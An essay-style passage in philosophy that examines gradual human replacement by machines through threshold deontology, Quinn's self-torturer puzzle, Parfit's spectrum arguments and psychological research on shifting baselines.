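In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) describes Alexander's worry as the charge that thresholds are "alien additions" to deontology, made to save it from counterexamples. She thinks the fairness of this charge depends on a more basic issue. One possible reply is that deontologists already need a way to settle conflicts between duties, such as letting the more stringent duty prevail. If the duty to rescue becomes more stringent as more people need rescue, the threshold is only the point where it and the conflicting duty balance, so nobody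 has to add it to the theory. Ellis would still ask how we compare the stringency of the two duties.

These thresholds apply to gradual replacement because stopping it might require people to do things that would normally be wrong. Suppose a government at step 20 could halt the process by imprisoning engineers who have broken no law. Suppose also that each step destroys 1 point of value, and that the ban on punishing innocent people gives way only if at least 30 points are at stake. If officials consider only the next step, just 1 point is ever at stake, so imprisoning the engineers is never permissible. If they consider all 80 remaining steps, 80 points are at stake and imprisoning them is permissible.

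The correct figure is the amount that the arrests would save. If lawful protest were certain to stop the process at step 40, arresting the engineers now would save only the 20 points lost in the meantime, which is not enough to override the ban. If protest had a 50% chance of working at step 40 and nothing else could stop the process, the arrests would save an expected 50 points, which is enough. So even if the threshold is definite, the verdict depends on a guess about politics twenty steps later. Officials who want to make arrests also have a motive to understate the chance that protest will work, which is a good reason to set the threshold high.

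### The last one per cent

Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone looks like a strong argument for a threshold at complete extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he expected most people to think that the first 99% of deaths would matter more than the last 1%. He disagreed because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still be to come.

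With a population of 8 billion, a war that killed 99% would leave 80 million people. The last 1% matter especially because of what they could do afterwards, so we can ask how this special importance is spread among them. Suppose that 80 million survivors would almost certainly rebuild civilisation, 8,000 would have a 90% chance and 80 would have a 10% chance. If the long future is worth 100 points, reducing the number of survivors from 8,000 to 80 lowers its expected value from 90 points to 10, although it kills only about one in a million of the original population.

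On these figures, nearly all the loss occurs after 99.9999% of people have died. But there is no exact number of survivors at which the future disappears. Each death makes recovery a little less likely, and the deaths that matter most for the future are concentrated in a small part of the scale. A scalar theorist can accept all of this, since Parfit was comparing the sizes of two differences. (Someone who thinks extinction is bad only for those who die would not accept that the long future belongs in the calculation.)

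When replacement is slow, the number of humans alive no longer indicates how much of the long future remains open. In the upload heirs' story, most of that future may survive even though no humans are left. In the dependants' story, it could be lost without any fall in the human population.

### Three ways to lose a hundred points

The shape of the loss can matter more than whether it has a sharp line. Suppose that humanity's situation is worth 100 points at step 0 and nothing, or almost nothing, at step 100. Value could fall in a straight line, by 1 point at each step. It could stay at 100 until a single cutoff, say at step 50, and then vanish all at once. Or it could follow a curve:

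value at step *n* = 100 / (1 + e^((*n* − 50)/5))

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. The table shows how much value is left at various steps.

| Step | Straight line | Single cutoff | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 99.97 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 99.75 |
| 30 | 70 | 100 | 98.2 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 88.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 11.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |

On the curve, value falls by less than 0.01 points at step 10 and by about 5 points at step 50, which is more than 800 times as much. Seventy-six of the 100 points are lost between steps 40 and 60, so someone with limited time and money would have good reason to concentrate on those twenty steps. But the losses at neighbouring steps always differ by less than 0.4 points. Concern can therefore be highly concentrated on one part of the process without beginning at a definite step.

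People often want a threshold because they think some parts of a process deserve far more attention than others. A scalar view can agree, as long as it doesn't assume that each further loss is equally bad, and this removes one of the main attractions of thresholds.

Real losses might well follow such a curve. If ten thousand engineers know how to run the power grid by hand, losing a hundred of them hardly matters. Once only a few teams are left, each retirement makes it harder to recover control, and after the last team has gone there is little more to lose. Workers' bargaining power may follow such a curve too. When machines take the first jobs, plenty of workers remain whose strikes would hurt, but by the time machines do nearly everything, losing one more job makes little difference.

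The 5 in the formula controls how concentrated the loss is. If we replace it with 0.5, the same 76 points disappear between steps 49 and 51. If we make it smaller still, the curve becomes almost indistinguishable from a single cutoff. So losses can range continuously from gradual to sudden, and scalar and threshold theorists disagree partly about where in that range a particular loss lies.

The shape of the curve also depends on how we number the steps. If we divided the middle of the series into many more stages and merged the early ones, each step could reduce the value by exactly 1 point, and the same history would appear as a straight line. To say that a loss is concentrated, we need a separate measure of how far the process has gone. Time is the most useful one for planning. If each step takes a year, three quarters of the loss on this curve will happen in two decades.

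Uncertainty can also make a sharp cutoff look smooth. Suppose a judge is sure that all the value disappears at one step, but thinks each of the hundred steps is equally likely to be the one. The value she expects to remain falls by 1 point a step, as in the straight line. If she thinks the cutoff is probably near step 50 and unlikely to be near either end, her expectations could follow the curve instead. She may therefore have the same reasons for concern in advance as someone who thinks there is no cutoff. Floris and Timmer would add that this averaging makes sense only if she is unsure where a real cutoff lies, and that it would not justify a line that nothing supports.

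### Someone at step 20

A person at step 20 might know about the rest of the series and be able to help stop it. If value falls in a straight line, humanity has lost 20 of its original 100 points, leaving 80 to save, and will lose another 10 with every ten steps of delay. She does not have to decide whether a catastrophe has happened, and she has no reason to think it is too early or too late to act.

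On the curve, humanity has lost only a quarter of a point by step 20. It would lose about 1.6 more points by step 30, another 10 by step 40, and a further 38 by step 50. She might reasonably accept the present arrangements while making sure people can still stop before step 40. That could take a lot of work at step 20 if laws are slow to change or if the people who could run things without machines are about to retire.

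If she believes in a single cutoff at step 50 and knows where it is, nothing has gone wrong yet, and nothing will for another twenty-nine steps. Her only worry is whether she can stop in time. If she knows only that society has not reached the cutoff, each of the eighty remaining steps has a 1 in 80 chance of being the one that destroys everything. The next step then carries an expected loss of 1.25 points, more than the loss per step on the straight line.

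As a threshold deontologist, she could argue, vote and go on strike at step 20, but she could not lie or imprison people to prevent one more small step. Whether she could lie or imprison people to prevent the remaining eighty would depend on how likely lawful methods were to work later. As a scalar utilitarian, she would also consider that likelihood, but she would judge the lies and imprisonment only by their effects.

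If she accepts a moderate discontinuity in moral status, she also has to consider how to treat the successors around her. Some may nearly have the mental capacities that would make them her equals. She should not treat them as tools merely because they fall just short of a line she cannot justify, even if they will eventually replace her.

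## Series in which every step is an improvement

None of those three curves ever rises, so the person at step 20 gives up nothing by stopping. But real steps towards replacement would probably bring benefits. At one step, machines might take over cancer screening because they miss fewer tumours than doctors do. At another, an automatic licensing office might give people an answer in seconds instead of weeks. If people gain something at every step and still end up somewhere terrible, it is hard to say which step they should have refused.

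### The self-torturer

"The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes the best-known series of this kind. A man agrees to wear an irremovable device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down for good. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, although the highest ones are agonising. Each week he can try all the settings before he decides, so he knows what lies ahead.

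At every setting, going one higher seems to bring him more money without making the pain noticeably worse. If he always accepts, he reaches setting 1,000 after about nineteen years, with $10 million and in constant agony, and he would gladly return all the money to get back to 0. His preferences are therefore circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

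We can imagine that each step in the hundred-step series makes everyone slightly healthier or richer and transfers 1% of all important decisions from people to machines. Nobody can reverse a step, because people soon forget how to do the work. A judge might prefer each step to the one before it but still prefer step 0, where people decide everything, to step 100, where they decide nothing.

An important difference between the two cases is that people can lose control without noticing. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, points out that pain is bad only because of how it feels. If the man really feels no difference, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000. People at step 42 may not notice that machines now make another 1% of the decisions, but someone could count them. Each step in this series therefore involves a real loss,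 and the puzzle is whether the benefit outweighs it.

Suppose the judge can score every stage on a single scale of value, and stage 100 scores 50 points lower than stage 0. The total change is the sum of the hundred steps between them, so the average step loses half a point, and at least one step loses at least that much. On these assumptions, the steps cannot all be improvements, even if every one looks like an improvement. To avoid this conclusion, the judge would have to deny that any single scale fits her preferences, as Quinn did for the self-torturer.

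### Keeping to a plan

Quinn thought that the self-torturer's circular preferences could be perfectly reasonable. He advised the man to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and stop there, even though going one setting further will look better when the time comes. The man can choose the point by considering only some of the settings, for example every fiftieth. These are far enough apart for him to feel the differences, so he may be able to rank them in the ordinary way and find the best one. Elson quotes Quinn's conclusion that rational choice has a "quasi-deontological aspect", meaning that a past decision can bind the man somewhat as a promise would, even when breaking it would satisfy his present preferences better.

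A judge of the hundred-step series could do the same with steps 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If she likes step 40 best, people should stop there. But moving to step 41 would then give everyone better dental care in exchange for another 1% of decisions, and the shortened series does not include step 41.

White (2017) describes planning as the most common solution to the puzzle. Its supporters disagree about which plans are reasonable and why the man should not revise his plan along the way. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the man would regret revising it. If he abandons his intention to stop at setting 25, he can expect to continue to the last setting, because he has no better reason to keep any later resolution.

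In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person has an excellent reason to stop later, because the last setting is unbearable. Suppose she planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26. She has more money, and her pain feels no different. If 26 is still an acceptable place to stop, it seems wrong to call her irrational. The same objection applies to Duncan Macintosh's suggestion of picking a stopping point at random from a safe range.

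This objection is convincing for somebody who really will stop at 26. Bratman's worry is more realistic for a society whose later decisions nobody today controls. In such a society, the case for a binding commitment depends on what its members expect their successors to do.

### Whether a small step makes a difference

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy challenge the assumption that neighbouring settings are equally painful. In their version of the experiment, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the self-torturer first tries the settings many times in different orders. Each time, she describes her pain with a phrase such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and afterwards she sees how often she used each phrase at each setting. Since she describes the lowest and highest settings very differently, the frequencies must change somewhere between two neighbours. She might say "moderately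 painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next.

Arntzenius and McCarthy think she should treat this as evidence of a difference in pain, even though she can't feel it in a direct comparison. Each advance then adds some expected pain, and at some point that added pain will outweigh the money. They conclude that preferring every advance is irrational.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also think the puzzle remains even without hidden differences. A smoker may reasonably think that the next cigarette is worth its tiny risk but that no amount of smoking is worth lung cancer. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer, she faces the same choice every time. Under orthodox theories of rational choice, on which people should maximise expected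 utility, her only rational options then seem to be always smoking or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and quits seems perfectly rational.

An example with numbers makes the orthodox answer look better. Suppose each step in the series brings a benefit worth 1.2 points and a 1% chance of permanently losing control, which would be a loss of 100 points. Each step is worth taking on its own, since its expected loss is only 1 point. After a hundred steps, people have gained 120 points and have a 63% chance of having lost control, for an expected loss of 63 points. If these numbers are right, people should take all hundred steps. Somebody horrified by a 63% chance of losing control, whatever the benefits, probably does not believe that 1.2 points of convenience justify a 1% chance of it, and so has a reason to refuse the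 early steps too.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's best example against the orthodox view is Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Scientists make him a single offer of $100,000 for one injection that will make his back very slightly worse. It seems permissible for him to accept, and perhaps he should. But he is choosing between the same amounts of pain and money as the self-torturer, so an orthodox theorist has to give them the same advice. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that what a person should do can depend on whether an offer belongs to a series.

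They make a similar point with a self-torturer who has amnesia. At each setting he believes that his pain comes from an accident and that nobody will make him another offer. He seems reasonable each time he accepts, but he ends up in agony. A government in which each minister sees only the proposal on her own desk is in much the same position.

### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman use vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion, to explain how a single offer differs from a series. (Raffman also proposed that vague words have several permissible stopping places.) Their main example is writing a book. An author who never writes will not finish, but no particular minute of writing is necessary. On any given Sunday afternoon she could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she reasoned this way every time, she would never finish it.

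On their account, a person with a vague project is required to do enough over the whole period to complete it acceptably, and is permitted to work on it at particular moments even if something else would be more rewarding. So a pattern of behaviour can be irrational even if none of the actions in it is, as with the author who never finishes her project but did not fail at any particular minute.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. She can refuse an offer that looks profitable for the sake of the second project, but refusing every offer would defeat the first. She is rational if she stops at any point that satisfies both. Likewise, people in the hundred-step series might want to govern themselves as well as to have better health and wealth. They could refuse the benefits of step 41 without claiming that it would ruin anything.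 If they never refuse and reach step 100, they have failed to govern themselves, although nobody can say at which step they failed.

Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast vague projects with buying milk on a route home that passes seven shops. At the start, the shopper doesn't need to stop at any particular shop, but after passing six, they must stop at the seventh to get milk. Gradual replacement may resemble buying milk more than it resembles a vague project such as writing a book. If only one team can still run the power grid by hand, keeping that team may be the last chance to retain control, and people would then be required to keep it rather than merely permitted to.

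The account does not help much in choosing a stopping point. Tenenbaum and Raffman say only that a person whose projects conflict must revise at least one of them, and they accept that there may be no best balance between pain and money. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), also disputes their description of what people want. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, because less pain is always better, and that it would be strange for an author to aim at a vague level of sufficiency. The same could be true of self-government. If deciding 70% of important matters is slightly better than deciding 69%, people can weigh each loss directly instead of aiming at a vague target.

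### The self-torturer as a sorites

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's puzzle is just a sorites argument about where bearable pain ends. At every setting, the self-torturer has to compare an increase in pain with a sum of money, and they think the puzzle comes from this comparison. Elson agrees about the comparison but replies that comparisons can produce sorites arguments too.

Elson begins with a case from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones, before nightfall. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a lesser pile, so the shepherd can always put off starting. Elson then makes the case exact by stipulating that a cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are ten hours of daylight. The finished cairn is worth 200 units of utility, and the shepherd loses 4 units for each stone he moves because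 he misses a television programme. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 140. If he waits any longer, he gets no cairn. When "cairn" is vague, the latest starting time is also vague, but it is still false that waiting is always best.

Elson's model of the self-torturer works the same way. Each setting adds 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of pain grows by about a third from one setting to the next. She should stop at setting 10, because the next one would add 5 units of utility from money but nearly 6 units of disutility from pain. If her preferences are vague, it is unclear over a range of settings whether she has reached the best one, and she should stop somewhere in that range. The claim that advancing is always better is then a tolerance premise, and we should reject it for the same reasons as any other.

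We can model the hundred-step series similarly by assuming that each step brings benefits worth 2 points and that the total harm from lost control after *n* steps is *n*²/40 points.

| Step | Total benefit | Total cost | Net change since step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 60 | 120 | 90 | +30 |
| 80 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 250 | −50 |

Step 40 is the best place to stop. Step 41 brings 2 points of benefit and 2.025 points of harm, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Every later step makes things worse, but people remain better off than at step 0 until step 80. For those forty steps, someone who asked only whether life was better than before the process began would be reassured while the situation deteriorated. People do not need to find step 40 exactly, though. Stopping at step 35 or 45 would lose only about 0.6 points compared with the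 best result.

This seems the best account of a series whose benefits and losses can be measured on one scale. It is a less complete answer to Quinn, because Elson admits that he has set aside the claim that neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. He also has to reject or explain away the intuition about Barry, since the model implies the same advice for a single offer as for a series.

Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* keeps more of Quinn's assumptions. Portmore grants that advancing always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that advancing sometimes fails another condition for being what the man ought to do. A judge who agreed could admit that step 41 is an improvement on step 40 and still oppose taking it. White considers both the planning solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete, and there is no agreed solution.

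### One chooser or many

The self-torturer is one person who suffers the results of his own choices. In gradual replacement, many people and institutions make the choices, and each contributes very little.

Series of this kind often look like conflicts of interest. Suppose there are 1,000 towns, and each can hand its administration to machines. Switching gives a town 1 point, but it weakens human control everywhere, which takes 0.002 points from every town. Each town does better by switching, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 switch, each gains 1 point and loses 2. The usual remedy is an agreement that binds every town.

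In "Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (2006), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that a community can damage its environment through many individually negligible acts even without conflict among its members, when they all want the same things and act as a single agent. Each additional car journey or factory seems worth its trivial effect on the air, but the community would rather have clean air and none of them than all of them and the resulting pollution. It is then in the self-torturer's position, and because its members already want the same things, an agreement among them would not help.

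Andreou's argument is a valuable addition to theories in which firms and states automate because they fear their rivals. If competition were the whole problem, a world government or a reliable treaty could solve it. On Andreou's argument, even a united humanity might approve each step on its merits and reach an outcome that all its members would reject. It would need a way to judge the series as a whole, such as a limit on the total number of decisions that machines may make.

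However, the argument depends on what counts as a negligible effect. If each factory causes a tiny but real amount of illness, a community that ignores it is miscounting, and should add up the harm before approving another factory. If an extra factory makes no difference to anybody's health, the community faces Quinn's puzzle in its original form. Most of the losses in the hundred-step series can probably be added up, as the illness can, although a gradual weakening of people's confidence or political habits would be hard to divide among the steps.

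### Spectrum arguments

A spectrum argument is about which outcomes are better, not about what someone should choose, as Quinn's puzzle is. It describes a series in which each outcome seems better than the one before it, yet the final outcome seems worse than the first.

*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) discusses an example that the philosopher Stuart Rachels used, which starts with an ecstatic pleasure that lasts an hour. A pleasure twice as long and only slightly less intense would be better. One twice as long again, and slightly less intense again, would be better still. After fifty doublings, the pleasure would last about 128 billion years. If by then it was barely noticeable, many people would deny that it was better than the ecstatic hour.

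Derek Parfit's most famous example starts with ten billion people whose lives all go extremely well. A larger population whose members were slightly less well off could be better, and an even larger one whose members were slightly worse off again could be better still. The series ends with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that this last population is better than the first.

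Pummer sets out the argument with three premises:

- **Small steps:** a finite series of levels of well-being runs from a very high level to a very low one, and neighbouring levels differ only slightly.
- **Worthwhile trade-offs:** for any number of people at one level, some larger number at the next level down would be better.
- **Transitivity:** if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

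Humans could be gradually replaced in steps, each with ten times as many successors as the last. Suppose the successors are all conscious and glad to be alive, but at each step they have slightly less freedom, friendship and knowledge. By step 100, astronomical numbers of them live in tiny simulated rooms and enjoy one mild sensation. If each step was an improvement, transitivity implies that step 100 is better than the original world of ten billion free and flourishing people.

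Some people would object to every step because they think adding happy lives does not make the world better. This objection blocks the population argument but not Rachels's, which concerns a single life. We could also avoid the objection by replacing the extra successors with extra years of mild comfort for those who already exist.

Someone who adds up well-being can accept all three premises and conclude that step 100 is best. They would then have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and the judge of this series would have to withdraw her verdict that it ended in catastrophe. Others question whether every step is small. If the level of well-being had to drop sharply somewhere, the series would contain a large and possibly recognisable loss. Pummer thinks we can avoid this objection by describing the steps in non-evaluative terms, such as slight changes in the intensity or duration of pleasure.

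### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity. They think each pleasure in the series can be better than the one before it, even though the last is worse than the first. Temkin defends this view at length in *Rethinking the Good* (2012).

On this view, a judge can keep her original beliefs about the hundred-step series, that every step was an improvement and that the end is a catastrophe. But she can no longer say which stage is best, since step 1 is better than step 0, step 2 is better than step 1, and so on up to step 100, which is worse than step 0. If she could move freely between stages, she might pay a little for each improvement, pay again to return to the start, and then be willing to repeat the cycle. Tenenbaum and Raffman are willing to allow some circular preferences, but find it hard to deny that repeating this cycle would be irrational.

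Thomas regards giving up transitivity as a desperate measure that threatens to leave our thinking about value and choice in disarray. We rely on transitivity constantly. If a doctor knows that surgery is better than drugs and that drugs are better than no treatment, she does not usually compare surgery with no treatment separately. Without transitivity, she would have to make that comparison, and the result might reverse her advice.

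### Whether spectrum arguments are sorites arguments

Parfit denied that spectrum arguments are just sorites arguments, which we might hope to reject without giving up anything important. In a sorites argument, he said, each step supposedly makes no difference, as when somebody takes one grain from a heap, whereas each step in a spectrum argument supposedly makes things better. He concluded that what is wrong with sorites arguments has no bearing on his own spectrum arguments.

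Pummer shows that this reply is too quick, although he also thinks the comparison with heaps is misleading. We can restate the argument to compare every population with the original ten billion people. Some population at the highest level is better than the original because it is larger. If some population at one level is better than the original, some population at the next level down is too. So some population at the lowest level is better than the original. The middle claim is a tolerance premise, since it implies that one small drop in level never changes whether some population is better than the original. It also follows from worthwhile trade-offs and transitivity, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of those.

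Thomas makes the same point about pleasures. A level of intensity is "super" if, for any pleasure at the original ecstatic level, some pleasure at that level would be better. The level just below ecstasy seems to be super, and if a level is super, the one slightly below it always seems to be super too, but a barely noticeable level surely isn't. This looks like an ordinary sorites argument, with "super" in place of "heap".

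He also constructs a spectrum argument that clearly fails because of vagueness. Say that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more intensity in total. If a slight reduction never turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that is not ecstatic, then a slightly weaker but much longer pleasure always outdoes the one before. By transitivity, a barely noticeable pleasure could outdo an ecstatic one, which is absurd. The argument wrongly assumes that "ecstatic" tolerates every small reduction. Since this argument has the structure that Parfit described, that structure alone does not show that the others avoid the same problem.

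Temkin raised a subtler objection. In a sorites series about heaps, every step goes in the expected direction, from more of a heap to less of one. In a spectrum argument, the outcomes supposedly get better and better until they are suddenly worse than the first, which seems to be the wrong direction. Thomas replies that the claim that a step makes things better may not be true of every step. For some steps, the claim may be true on most admissible ways of making "better" precise and false on a few. As the series continues, the later pleasures can then be better than the first on fewer and fewer of these precisifications. This would also explain why we are tempted to accept each step, because the claim that it is an improvement is always true or very nearly true.

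On this view, the trade-off premise is false, but it is vague at which step it fails. The view keeps transitivity and requires only an account of vagueness, which we need anyway. Thomas claims only that we cannot dismiss the view by pointing to features that all spectrum arguments share, not that it is correct for every such argument.

### The price of refusing a trade-off

Pummer argues that rejecting worthwhile trade-offs leads to hypersensitivity, in which a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another. In Pummer's view, this problem does not arise for heaps.

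Suppose somebody thinks that the trade-offs fail at level 50, so that no number of people at level 49 could be better than one million people at level 50. Compare three populations:

- A has one million people at level 50.
- B has one trillion people at level 50.
- C has one trillion people at level 49.

If a radically larger number of equally good lives is radically better, then B is radically better than A. But C is not better than A. The drop of one level from B to C therefore removes B's whole advantage over A, however many people B contains.

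An obvious reply is that the drop from B to C is not slight, because it affects a trillion people. Parfit observed that the greatest mass of milk might consist of many bottles with a single drop in each. Pummer accepts this point and revises the argument so that only one person's level falls at a time. The revised argument starts with population A, lowers one person from level 50 to 49, and adds enough new people at level 49 to make the result better. It then does the same with the next person. If some number of new people is always enough, after a million rounds everyone is at level 49, and by transitivity the final population is better than A. But the objector denied that any population at level 49 could be better than A, and so must accept that in some round no number of additional good lives could make up for lowering one person by one level.

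That is very hard to believe and, as with other cases of hypersensitivity, it doesn't help to say that the decisive round is vague.

Heaps are different because extra grains do not always make a pile more of a heap. If we spread sand in a nearly flat layer, adding a trillion grains only gives us a larger flat layer. We can therefore deny that more grains always compensate for a flatter shape without implying that one slight flattening destroys something enormous. Pummer takes this to show that two arguments with the same structure can need different answers.

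His derivation assumes that many more good lives are much better than fewer. People who reject this assumption can consider suffering instead, since it is harder to deny that far more people in equal misery would be far worse. They can then make a similar argument that starts with a few people in agony and ends with a huge number whose lives are only just bad.

Parfit later hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that some outcomes are only imprecisely equal, meaning that neither is better although they are not exactly as good as each other. At some step, the larger population would then be imprecisely equal to the smaller one instead of better. Thomas notes that this kind of answer does not explain why the step looked like an improvement, and he suggests combining it with vagueness. Neither imprecision nor vagueness removes Pummer's objection, because B would still be radically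 better than A while C would not be better at all.

Thomas and Pummer are both persuasive because they answer different questions. Vagueness can explain why we accept each step and why we cannot find the one that fails, but it doesn't make it less implausible that one does. How implausible it is to reject a trade-off depends on the nature of value, so treating a spectrum argument as just another sorites paradox leaves the hardest part unresolved.

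### When the gains are real

Someone who accepts that "better than" is transitive cannot consistently believe both that every step in a replacement series is an improvement, all things considered, and that the end is worse than the start. They can, however, deny that a step is an improvement overall while accepting that it has real benefits. Machines at step 70 may cure a disease that people could not, for example, but the losses from that step may outweigh the benefit to patients.

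She should also ask how the loss could be distributed across the steps. Suppose that 99 of the 100 steps each add 1 point of value, but humanity's situation after all 100 is 50 points worse than at the start. The remaining step must have destroyed 149 points. Unless that step set off a chain of larger changes, the value of humanity's situation would be hypersensitive to it.

It is usually more plausible that many steps were slight losses that looked like gains than that a single step was the mistake. People see the benefits quickly and in one place, as when a licence arrives in seconds, while the loss of control spreads over every later decision. In the model with a peak at step 40, sixty steps are losses of this kind, averaging 1.5 points each.

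The judge might examine the steps carefully and find neither a large hidden loss nor a long run of small ones. Each generation of the edited descendants, for example, might be healthier and wiser than its parents and just as free. This evidence would give her a reason to doubt her verdict on step 100, just as her confidence in that verdict gives her a reason to doubt that every step was a gain.

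## How slow change shifts the standard of judgement

So far, the judge of the hundred-step series has kept the same standard, even when she could not say exactly where the threshold was. Someone who lived through the series might change her standard along the way. She could accept step 70 because she had got used to step 69, although step 70 would have horrified her at step 0. Psychologists and ecologists have studied such shifts in people's judgments of colours, faces, weather and fish stocks.

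### Blue dots

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people apply a category when its members become rarer or more common. In the first, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. Half of the dots initially came from the blue end of the range. For one group, that share stayed the same and their judgments hardly changed. For the other group, it fell in stages to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

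The shift was hard to prevent. In an experiment with 39 students, it appeared even though the researchers had warned people that blue dots would become less common. In another, with 91 students, they told some people to judge each colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift, and adding the bonus reduced it but did not remove it.

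A fourth experiment, with 37 students, compared a gradual fall in blue dots with a sudden one and found shifts of about the same size. The shift therefore did not depend on the change being slow, though people often cite this research in discussions of creeping change.

Levari and colleagues found similar results with more complex categories. In one experiment, 48 students judged a series of 800 faces. When threatening faces became rare for some of the students, those students began to see milder faces as threats. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

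### When bad things become common

In all of these experiments, the members of the category became rarer. The opposite case matters more here, because harms become more common in a series that gets worse. Levari and colleagues tested it once, with 22 students. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue end of the range rose from 6% to 50%, and these students became less likely to call dots in the middle of the range blue. If people judged harms in the same way, they would stop counting mild harms as harms once severe ones became common.

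This is thin evidence for such a large claim. It comes from one small experiment on colour, and the researchers did not test what happens when threatening faces or unethical proposals become more common.

The other experiments may still be relevant, because what people are losing becomes rarer. Suppose humans make half of all major decisions at step 50 and 6% at step 94. If people's idea of a "human decision" widened as the students' idea of blue did, they might start to include cases in which an official signs whatever a machine proposes. They would then overestimate how much control they had kept, and a narrower idea of harm would also make the loss look smaller.

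Nobody seems to have tested this, and rarity does not always make people apply a category more broadly. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching through images often miss rare items.

### Five years of strange weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied a slower change outside the laboratory. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

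People wrote more about the weather when it was unusual, but this effect wore off. In the coldest quarter of the sample, a week 3°C colder than the old average at first prompted extra comment, but it no longer did in counties that had been this cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, although those estimates are less precise. People seemed to judge the temperature against the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

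People may have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying better coats, so that the cold no longer bothered them. Or it may have bothered them as much as ever but no longer surprised them. To find out which, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting. The researchers concluded that people had come to regard the weather as normal without adapting to it.

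In 40 simulations of the American climate in the twenty-first century under high emissions, temperatures rose far above 1981–2010 levels. Measured against this moving baseline, however, they were only slightly above normal, and in 26% of years they were below it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each step in the hundred-step series takes a year and reduces human control by 1 point, from 100 at the start. A judge compares each year with the average of the years from two to eight years earlier. That average is always 5 points higher than the present level, so she sees a fall of 5 points at step 10, at step 50 and at step 90. If it takes a fall of 10 points to alarm her, she will never be alarmed, whereas a judge who compared each year with step 0 would be alarmed at step 10. The moving baseline shows her how fast control is falling but not how much has gone. (If she thought in proportions,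 she would notice more towards the end. At step 90, control has fallen from 15 to 10, which is a third, but by then there is little left to save.)

An important limitation of the Twitter study here is that Moore and colleagues measured what people found worth mentioning. People can stop talking about something, such as a long illness or a corrupt government, and still think it is bad. The researchers leave the connection with people's beliefs and political views for further research. They also note that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

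### A slope that looks like a step

If gradual change is easy to overlook, presenting it differently might help. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, compared two ways of showing the same trend. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

In the main experiment, 766 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Each person then saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019, showing either the average winter temperature or only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the two kinds of graph in pairs with equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures.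 They also thought the town's temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with records from five real lakes and 235 people, and found a similar difference, of 7.8 to 6.7.

Another experiment, with 392 people, suggests that one reason is that a freezing record makes change look more sudden. Of those who saw a freezing record, 73% said the data contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a sudden shift also rated the impact of climate change higher.

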